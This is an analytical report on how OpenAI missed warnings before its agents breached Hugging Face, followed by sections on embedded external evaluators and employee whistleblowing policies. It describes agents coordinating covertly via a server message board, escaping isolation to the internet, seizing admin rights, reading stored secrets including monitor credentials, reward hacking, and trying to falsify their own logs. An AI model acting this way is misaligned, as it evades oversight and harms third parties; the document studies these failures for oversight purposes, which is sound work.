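| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | Hugging Face | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Security staff | They stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

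### The note on the server

The first sign, on May 12, looked harmless. An agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) could not get a file it needed during training, so it left a note on a server that supplied software to many agents at once: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began leaving notes too, and the server came to be used as a message board. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work separately and without internet access, but by May 26 some of them had found a way onto the internet.

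Around that date, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI has not explained how the team interpreted this or whom it told. The leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know about the message board.

Models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI has studied the problem for a decade and fixes most of the tricks it finds. The team may therefore have seen the note asking for a file as one more routine trick to fix, much as NASA came to treat foam damage as a repair job.

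At about the time the team saw agents breaking rules inside OpenAI, other agents were already misusing Hugging Face's service. On May 26, agents on another project used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which they had found exposed online, to create a repository and run an unauthorized program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach, but a search of that day's logs would have made the rule-breaking inside OpenAI look much more serious.

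### The alert in June

On June 27 a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a scan for open connections) inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using a server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

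These responders understood much of what was happening, so their advice is harder to explain than the lack of a response in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report included none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible reason for the advice is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alert had an innocent explanation.

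Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hacking test in 100 is getting out of control, and that a port sweep occurs in 90% of those tests and 30% of the others. A sweep then raises the probability that a test is getting out of control only from 1% to about 3%. Suppose also that agents set up a secret message board in 50% of the tests that are getting out of control and 0.5% of the others. If the two signs are independent within each group of tests, seeing both raises the probability to about 75%. The message board was much stronger evidence than the sweep that set off the alarm.

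Stopping the test would probably have caused little disruption. When the server failed a week later, OpenAI's hacking tests resumed within about three days. Even if the responders had thought a breach was only 3% likely, a short stop would have been worthwhile as long as a breach was more than about 33 times as bad as the delay.

They could also have checked who controlled the server. On the evening before the alert, agents gained administrator rights over it and created two administrator accounts. Either account would have shown that the agents had gone well beyond scanning.

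### The repair in July

By July 4 the agents were using the server so heavily that it stopped working. On July 5 responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that agents had taken over the server. The responders took it offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

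This was a quick and sensible response to a break-in. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Similarly, some of the Israeli officers who reviewed Hamas's attack plan in 2023 did not know that Aman had found an earlier version.

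The responders treated the episode as a security problem, so they looked for the vulnerability in the server and closed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that even the later breach at first looked like mainly a security issue. But what the agents had learned was also part of the problem. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board, and on July 8 agents that had trained while the old board existed set up a new one. By then agents had also regained access to the internet.

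The incident might have looked more serious if the tests had stayed paused until someone explained why the agents attacked the server. That explanation would have involved the May observation, the June alert and the way OpenAI trained the agents, and would probably have taken more than two days to find.

### Eleven days without an alarm

OpenAI appears not to have noticed for 11 days that the agents had regained internet access. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

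On July 19, the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. This did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended days before. But if someone had paused the test within half an hour of the alert, the agents would probably not have got that far.

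The public learned about the earlier signs gradually. In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and did not mention what staff had seen in May and June. It may not yet have connected those signs to the breach. In the technical report five weeks later, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake.

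### The emails to executives

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with a broader concern about how the company monitored its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times reported this on September 29, in an article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

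The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. The account of what happened afterwards comes only from the employees, who spoke without the company's permission. It is also unclear whether they had predicted that a model might escape or had made a more general complaint.

Unlike the other signs, which were things that models had done, this warning was about whether OpenAI would notice such things. OpenAI's own findings support it. Before the breach, the company was monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

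That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with hindsight. A day is also much less notice than its staff already had. The internal team saw the message board more than six weeks before the breach, and the on-call staff investigated their alert two weeks before it. Acting on these findings would have helped, as would better monitoring.

The executives' answer is easier to defend given what they knew. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, so the executives had no earlier case to learn from. Monitoring is also expensive because it requires the 20% extra computing mentioned earlier.

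But the breach also left computing idle, because it was one of the reasons for the two-week training pause described earlier. If monitoring takes 20% extra computing, ten weeks of it would use about as much as a two-week pause leaves idle, and the breach came less than nine weeks after the first note on the server. OpenAI would have had to run the monitoring even if no breach had been coming, but it could have used much less computing by monitoring only the hacking tests, in which it had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards.

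Release pressure may explain less than the emails suggest. OpenAI never planned to release the internal research model that did most of the damage, so no launch date depended on its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Because executives wanted fast tests for commercial models, staff may have got into the habit of testing research models quickly too, but nothing published so far shows this.

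*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, includes harsher criticism from Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of Abundant Security. He said OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than about strengthening its infrastructure. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions.

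OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, acknowledged in reply that the company needed to improve faster, and said that it takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. But these two employees had already reached top executives, so a lack of channels was not their main problem.

### Whether the refusal affected later warnings

There is no public evidence that the on-call staff knew about the emails or that schedules influenced their advice on the June alert. The order of events does allow for a connection. If the staff had learned that executives wanted tests to keep moving, they might have hesitated to stop one, which would be a clear case of the feedback loop. But they may simply have trusted the isolated environment to hold.

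OpenAI's internal messages may contain the missing evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Useful evidence would include what the May team wrote to its managers, how often on-call staff had stopped a test before June 27, and what response those staff got.

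There is better evidence that OpenAI missed warning signs because nobody was looking for them. After the breach, it reviewed records of millions of past model runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, especially when their normal tools did not work. Some were rewarded for this, which taught the model to do it again. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had also become more common.

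OpenAI's test scores contained another clue, but someone reading them as a measure of hacking ability would have seen only a difficult test. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, then given it problems that it may have had no honest way to solve.

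So OpenAI faced at least two problems. Someone had to look for the clues in the training records and test scores, and more monitoring would help with that. It would not help with the emails, because someone had to agree to what the employees asked. The June alert falls between these two problems, because the staff understood what the agents were doing but apparently not how far it could go.

### Reports from outside researchers

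The Times also reported that outside security researchers had found flaws that exposed OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed its code and users' chat logs. The researchers said the company initially disregarded their reports. Pusateri said OpenAI acts promptly on such reports.

These reports were about outsiders getting into OpenAI's systems, whereas the breach involved models getting out. At least one such discovery also came too late to be a warning. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe gaining access to several employees' ChatGPT accounts on July 25, after the breach. Still, if OpenAI was slow to respond to outsiders as well as to its own staff, that would suggest a wider problem with how it handled security warnings.

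OpenAI has since given outsiders more reason to report security flaws by raising its top reward for an exceptional critical flaw to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). On November 2, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would work with its teams to test its defenses. Higher rewards will probably attract more weak reports as well as good ones, so OpenAI will also need enough people to read them.

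### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important change is to treat uncertainty as a reason to stop. Its new monitors page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, Columbia's engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger before managers would request pictures.

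The company also announced changes to its incident response plan:

- Certain behaviors will trigger escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents.
- The plan will specify which security and safety teams must join a response.
- It will also settle who can pause an activity and who can approve a restart.
- New tools will let responders stop every test of a given type, and OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

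These changes closely match the failures of May, June and July. Under the new triggers, the internal team would have had to escalate the message board in May. The on-call staff would have had much less discretion to let the test continue in June, and someone would have had to approve the restart on July 7.

The triggers' close fit to the last incident is also a weakness, since future incidents may not resemble it, as OpenAI itself warned. OpenAI has promised audits to look for new kinds of bad behavior and plans to test its alarms regularly with automated probes, much like planting test cases with known answers. The audits and probes may matter more in the long run than the triggers.

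False alarms will create pressure to relax the 30-minute rule. As an invented example, suppose staff receive 20 severe alerts a week, 19 of them false, and can clear 80% of the false ones in time. They would still pause about four harmless activities a week. Researchers would complain, and the simplest way to satisfy them would be to count fewer alerts as severe. OpenAI could then apply the rule less and less often without changing its wording.

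The new system also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That is reassuring for now, but a more capable model's attempts might affect them.

OpenAI has carried out at least some of the plan. In August it began requiring monitoring for all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. By November 18 its monitoring covered all internal tool use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The automatic stop for training runs that reach the internet, described earlier, is another response to the kind of behavior the team saw in May.

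On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior, along with six reports on behavior from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The two employees had written to executives and received an answer, but nobody seems to have checked whether it was a good one. Whether the new process would have helped them depends on whether it requires executives to give a reason for rejecting a concern and lets someone else review that reason.

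### Incidents at other companies

Axios reported that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. 杨 adds Google and writes that the models acted without the companies' knowledge. Including OpenAI, four leading developers therefore had tests that failed to contain a model, and their monitoring apparently failed to catch it in time.

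ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes Anthropic's and Meta's admissions as a reaction to OpenAI's. Perhaps the two companies searched their old records only after seeing what had happened at OpenAI, which would be another case of missing something because nobody had looked. Or they may have known already and decided it was now easier to speak.

It is much less clear whether staff at these companies had seen earlier signs. The press accounts of their incidents describe what the models did but, unlike OpenAI's record, don't show who noticed what and when. This makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI handled its warnings unusually badly, since a company looks worse when it publishes a detailed account of its mistakes than when it publishes a short statement.

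The same caution applies to counts of incidents. According to 杨, OpenAI has had the most, with more than ten cases, including attempts to break into a US government website. This may be partly because OpenAI chose to look for such behavior and report it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety policies, blamed poor security and careless training at the company but did not think its competitors were much better.

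## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have checked its executives' answer to the two employees who wrote to them about monitoring. Some AI companies now let outsiders see internal evidence and publish their own conclusions. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. It agreed with Anthropic that the risks were very low but found that one report did not contain enough evidence to show this.

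### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Because it treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, it concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

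At first, three of the 16 participants thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the model probably did not meet the threshold and one had not said. METR also saw the survey's wording, which had other problems:

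- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", meaning any probability below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%.
- The survey told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and it described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".
- METR's earlier experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work.

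Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers, which is a form of one-sided feedback. Suppose, hypothetically, that four of the 16 participants think the model meets the threshold, but one of them and three of the other twelve misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first round then produces six alarming answers, three of them mistaken. Rechecking only those six leaves three, while rechecking everyone would give the true number, four. This bias is small, but it always makes the model look safer. Staff may also feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, although METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

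METR also objected to the argument itself. It said AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. It also said Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would provide early warning about other fields.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own test results and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field during months of public use. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer who has to wait months for it can't warn a company in time to affect the decision to release a model. Safe landings similarly reassured NASA, though METR also had independent tests.

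METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements, so it wrote a second version of its review that allowed for both changes. Even with them, METR judged the evidence inadequate. METR (2026) published both versions of the review before Anthropic's revised report was public, so they do not show whether Anthropic made the changes.

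Anthropic had published the five alarming answers in the model's system card but left them out of the Risk Report's headline result. Tullock would have expected ordinary summarizing to cause this kind of loss. METR drew readers' attention back to the five answers and added the missing answer, which Anthropic's summary had counted as reassuring.

### What METR could see and publish

The terms of METR's access are clearer in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In the report under review, Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6's own actions might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. On February 11, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text, including five passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team asked more than two dozen questions, mostly through a shared messaging channel and comments on the draft.

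METR checked whether Anthropic had good reasons for the five redactions, whether it had balanced those reasons fairly against the public's interest, and whether the redactions affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had removed four passages to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found all five redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Readers now know that an outsider has read the redacted passages and does not think the redactions hide anything important.

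METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25, and Anthropic had revised its report by March 3. The revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR kept its main objection, which was that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests partly because it recognized them as tests.

METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic privately gave it more information, which the public can't check. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed on 4% of them. A basic human check of that 4% reassured METR. METR did at least describe this gap, so readers could form their own view of it.

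Anthropic also had power over METR's text. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it could remove sensitive information from both reviews, and METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it let METR say publicly from the start that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. There is no sign that the veto softened these two reviews, but a reviewer who expected a company to use its veto would have a reason to write more gently.

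### The internal stress-testing team

Anthropic also gave METR a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. The year before, the company had released an internal review alongside METR's with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

An internal team knows the company's systems and where to look for problems, but its members work for the company they are criticizing. METR knows less about the systems but has more freedom to publish. Sharing the team's draft with METR combines some of these advantages. If managers later persuaded the team to tone down its criticism, METR would already have seen the stronger version. METR did not say how much its objections overlapped with the team's, so it is hard to tell how much the draft helped.

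### What employee-like access means

For both reviews, METR relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to send. An embedded assessment lets evaluators look for themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organization GovAI, describes how such assessments could work.

Evaluators would usually work in the company's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. They would see as much as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Using all three sources matters because each can expose gaps in the others. For instance, a document may describe a careful review process, while the staff who run it know people skip it when busy.

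Charnock and colleagues say one risk to companies is that employees might tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. For an early-warning pipeline, this is one of the main benefits of having evaluators inside the company. Employees who stay silent because they expect their managers to reject a warning may still mention it to an outsider who works alongside them. But some employees may become more guarded around evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see.

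An assessment can last for a fixed period, continue until the evaluators have answered their questions, or be permanent. Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent access because AI companies' systems change quickly. Other industries have precedents for this. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

If evaluators cannot yet have permanent access, someone has to decide when they visit. A company that chooses the date may invite them when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to prepare. Visits after serious incidents or major changes put scarce evaluators where they are most needed, but depend on the company to report what happened. Surprise visits show normal conditions but are difficult to organize where security is strict. Charnock and colleagues suggest regular visits, with extra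 ones after important events.

Evaluators could publish a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that the assessment took place, or nothing at all. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Evaluators would also have a right to a published response, a right that Washington's air traffic controllers never had. The company would say which recommendations it accepted, with a timeline, and why it rejected the others.

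Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of escalation for serious findings:

- no formal procedure
- a named senior employee responsible for safety
- an independent oversight body, such as the board
- a government body

They recommend that companies adopt the second and third levels now and add the fourth for serious concerns that the company's own oversight has failed to resolve. At Anthropic, the senior employee would be the Responsible Scaling Officer, so an evaluator who disagreed with the company's final decision on risk would be reporting to one of the two people who made it. This makes the right to go to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust much more important.

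### From two pilots to a commitment

METR carried out the first two embedded assessments in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic studying part of its internal monitoring. METR's public report described no formal route for escalating a finding if Anthropic refused to act on it. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face breach. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Because there was so much material, they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the project.

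In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

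On October 15 Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team had begun work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), on the French site Clubic, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. This removes the veto METR had objected to, but Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has talked to other organizations, including Hugging Face.

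In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

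| Assessment | People | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Covered only part of the internal monitoring |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | A small team | 6 days | Could not query the model or directly access infrastructure data |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Ongoing | Anthropic can require some redactions |
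| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | Limited access, and restrictions on publishing what employees say |

The new projects are much larger than the pilots. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with the three person-weeks METR spent at Anthropic in March.

OpenAI's program seems to fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but noted that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The program may still be a step toward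 full access.

METR does not appear to have published findings yet from its inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents, in which models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during hacking tests. Its embedded team does not appear to have published a report either. Under the schedule that Charnock and colleagues recommend, the team's first report would be due by mid-January 2027.

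### Who can choose, dismiss and overrule the assessor

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't choose or remove its supervisors, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and let them in voluntarily. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

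Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Charnock and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that excluding everyone with connections would be impractical because so few people have the necessary expertise. They prefer disclosure, staff rotation and waiting periods before evaluators can join a company they assessed.

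Money seems to be less of a problem, at least for METR. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR (2026) announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably afford to lose a client. But it needs access to companies' systems for much of its work, and it could lose that access by offending them.

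METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate when Anthropic could still have vetoed the review. But METR agreed with the conclusion, and Opus 4.6 was already on sale. A finding that would delay a valuable new model would be a much harder test.

Goodfire's project looks less like an independent check. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that participants said an organization should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Goodfire may well make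 OpenAI's models safer, but somebody else should judge whether it has succeeded.

Control over the text matters most for weak signals. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has some justification, since an outsider could easily misunderstand a casual remark. But it is most likely to keep weak signals out of the report, because they are often things that an employee has noticed and nobody can yet prove.

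Apollo did win the right to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. Readers would know that information was missing, though not what the employee said.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could use its power to request an outside review of a risk report instead of leaving that decision to management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and recommends that it do so at least for the next one.

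### The audit that Illinois requires

The Illinois law SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The same section requires developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

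So a company can't skip the audit in a year when it expects bad results. But it still hires the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law rather than the safety of a model. A company with a weak framework could pass, just as the confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport met the relevant standards.

A compliance audit could still catch lapses such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised report, if it covers whether a company followed its own framework. It would also give someone outside the company a regular reason to ask for records.

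### Secrecy and cost

Companies have good reason to be careful about whom they let in, because evaluators may overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn how engineers solve problems, which could help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, supervised access, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a rival. With strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less of a risk than an employee who is free to join a competitor.

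Legal risks are harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's findings could end up in court in the same way. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators. This is an argument for making assessments compulsory, so that companies aren't put at a disadvantage for being careful.

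Hosting evaluators also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. The burden may be heavier for the evaluators, because few organizations can do this work. Every person METR sends to Anthropic is unavailable to test another company's model before release.

These costs still look modest next to those of a serious incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was seeking this kind of work, but OpenAI's own account supports the point about timing. It is less certain that embedded evaluators would have recognized the early signs, since OpenAI's on-call staff saw some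 of them and let the test continue.

### How independent bodies can soften warnings

An assessor can be independent of the company and still come under pressure from others. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues saw some appeal in an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines the results of many separately developed models. But they noted that the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates of risk, and that its reports had historically understated the pace of climate change. The paper presents this as a known weakness and does not demonstrate it, but the mechanism is plausible because the most reluctant member has a lot of influence over wording that every member has to accept.

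An international body for AI would face similar pressure. Developers have commercial reasons to play down their models' risks, and governments may not want to hold back their own companies. A smaller body could face less pressure, but the workshop participants thought it might struggle to win trust or get the information it needed.

Evaluators who write separate reports don't have to agree on wording. Jackson and colleagues argue that when risk models built on different assumptions disagree, the disagreement is useful because it shows which assumptions matter most. Disagreement between evaluators should be useful for the same reason. OpenAI has brought in four organizations, which could in principle reveal such disagreements, but it has given each a different subject. If one misses a danger, the other three may have no reason to look for it.

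## Employee reporting channels and disclosure laws

An employee whose manager dismisses a warning can take it to someone else in the company, to a government agency or to the public. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may also listen to the warning, but they can't protect the employee's job. Until recently, employees of AI companies had few protections designed for this situation.

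### The letter of 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them much because it covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

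The signatories wanted an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and outside organizations. They also wanted protection for people who went public after internal reporting had failed.

Companies have since met much of the first demand, at least in their written policies. OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, two months before the letter. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, in October 2024 it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, after a damaging public dispute over its restrictive agreements. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025.

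Employees have gained less freedom to raise safety concerns publicly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their agreements could restrict public disclosures about safety but not reports to regulators. Anthropic said its agreements contained no such restrictions.

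### What the three companies offer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates reporting policies on 29 points, from the number of channels to the right of appeal. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google DeepMind 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Despite these similar scores, the policies differ a lot in what happens to a safety warning.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
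| Published policy | Yes | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | Only Google's general code of conduct |
| Anonymity | Hotline that can exchange messages with the reporter | Hotline that can exchange messages with the reporter | Helpline, but the reporter has to check back for questions |
| Who handles a safety warning | Compliance team, with subject experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive outside that officer's chain of command | Board committee, compliance, legal and HR share oversight |
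| Access to the board | Compliance may refer a concern to a board committee | Board gets quarterly updates | Staff can write to the audit committee about misconduct by top executives |
| Retaliation | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Duty to reply | Tells the reporter when the review ends, with no deadline | No fixed deadline found by Future of Life Institute | Acknowledgment in 7 days, an update in 30 and an outcome in 90, by its own account |

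Some of these entries are uncertain. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, but OpenAI's published policy provides for it. The institute also gave Google DeepMind almost no credit for its reply times, although the company chose the most generous option in the survey. Google DeepMind has not published the internal policies behind that answer, so outsiders can't check it.

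All three companies say their investigators can open an inquiry into senior managers without management's approval. That would be a real safeguard, but at Anthropic the usual recipient of a report is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps make the final decision on whether a model's risk is acceptable. Under the version of the policy that Anthropic published in 2025, a report about this officer went to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their policies.)

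Google staff have a narrow route to the board. They can write to its audit committee, anonymously if they like, about misconduct by the chief executive, the chief executive's direct reports or senior vice presidents. A report that one of these people had made an honest but dangerous mistake might not qualify. Staff who report anonymously through the ordinary helpline must check back, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, has no way to contact them. If they forget, an investigator's question could go unanswered, which matters most when the warning is ambiguous.

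### OpenAI's revised policy

In January 2026, OpenAI expanded its policy from 3 pages to 13 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy now treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, investigates those that credibly allege a violation, and normally gives the reporter an update within 30 days.

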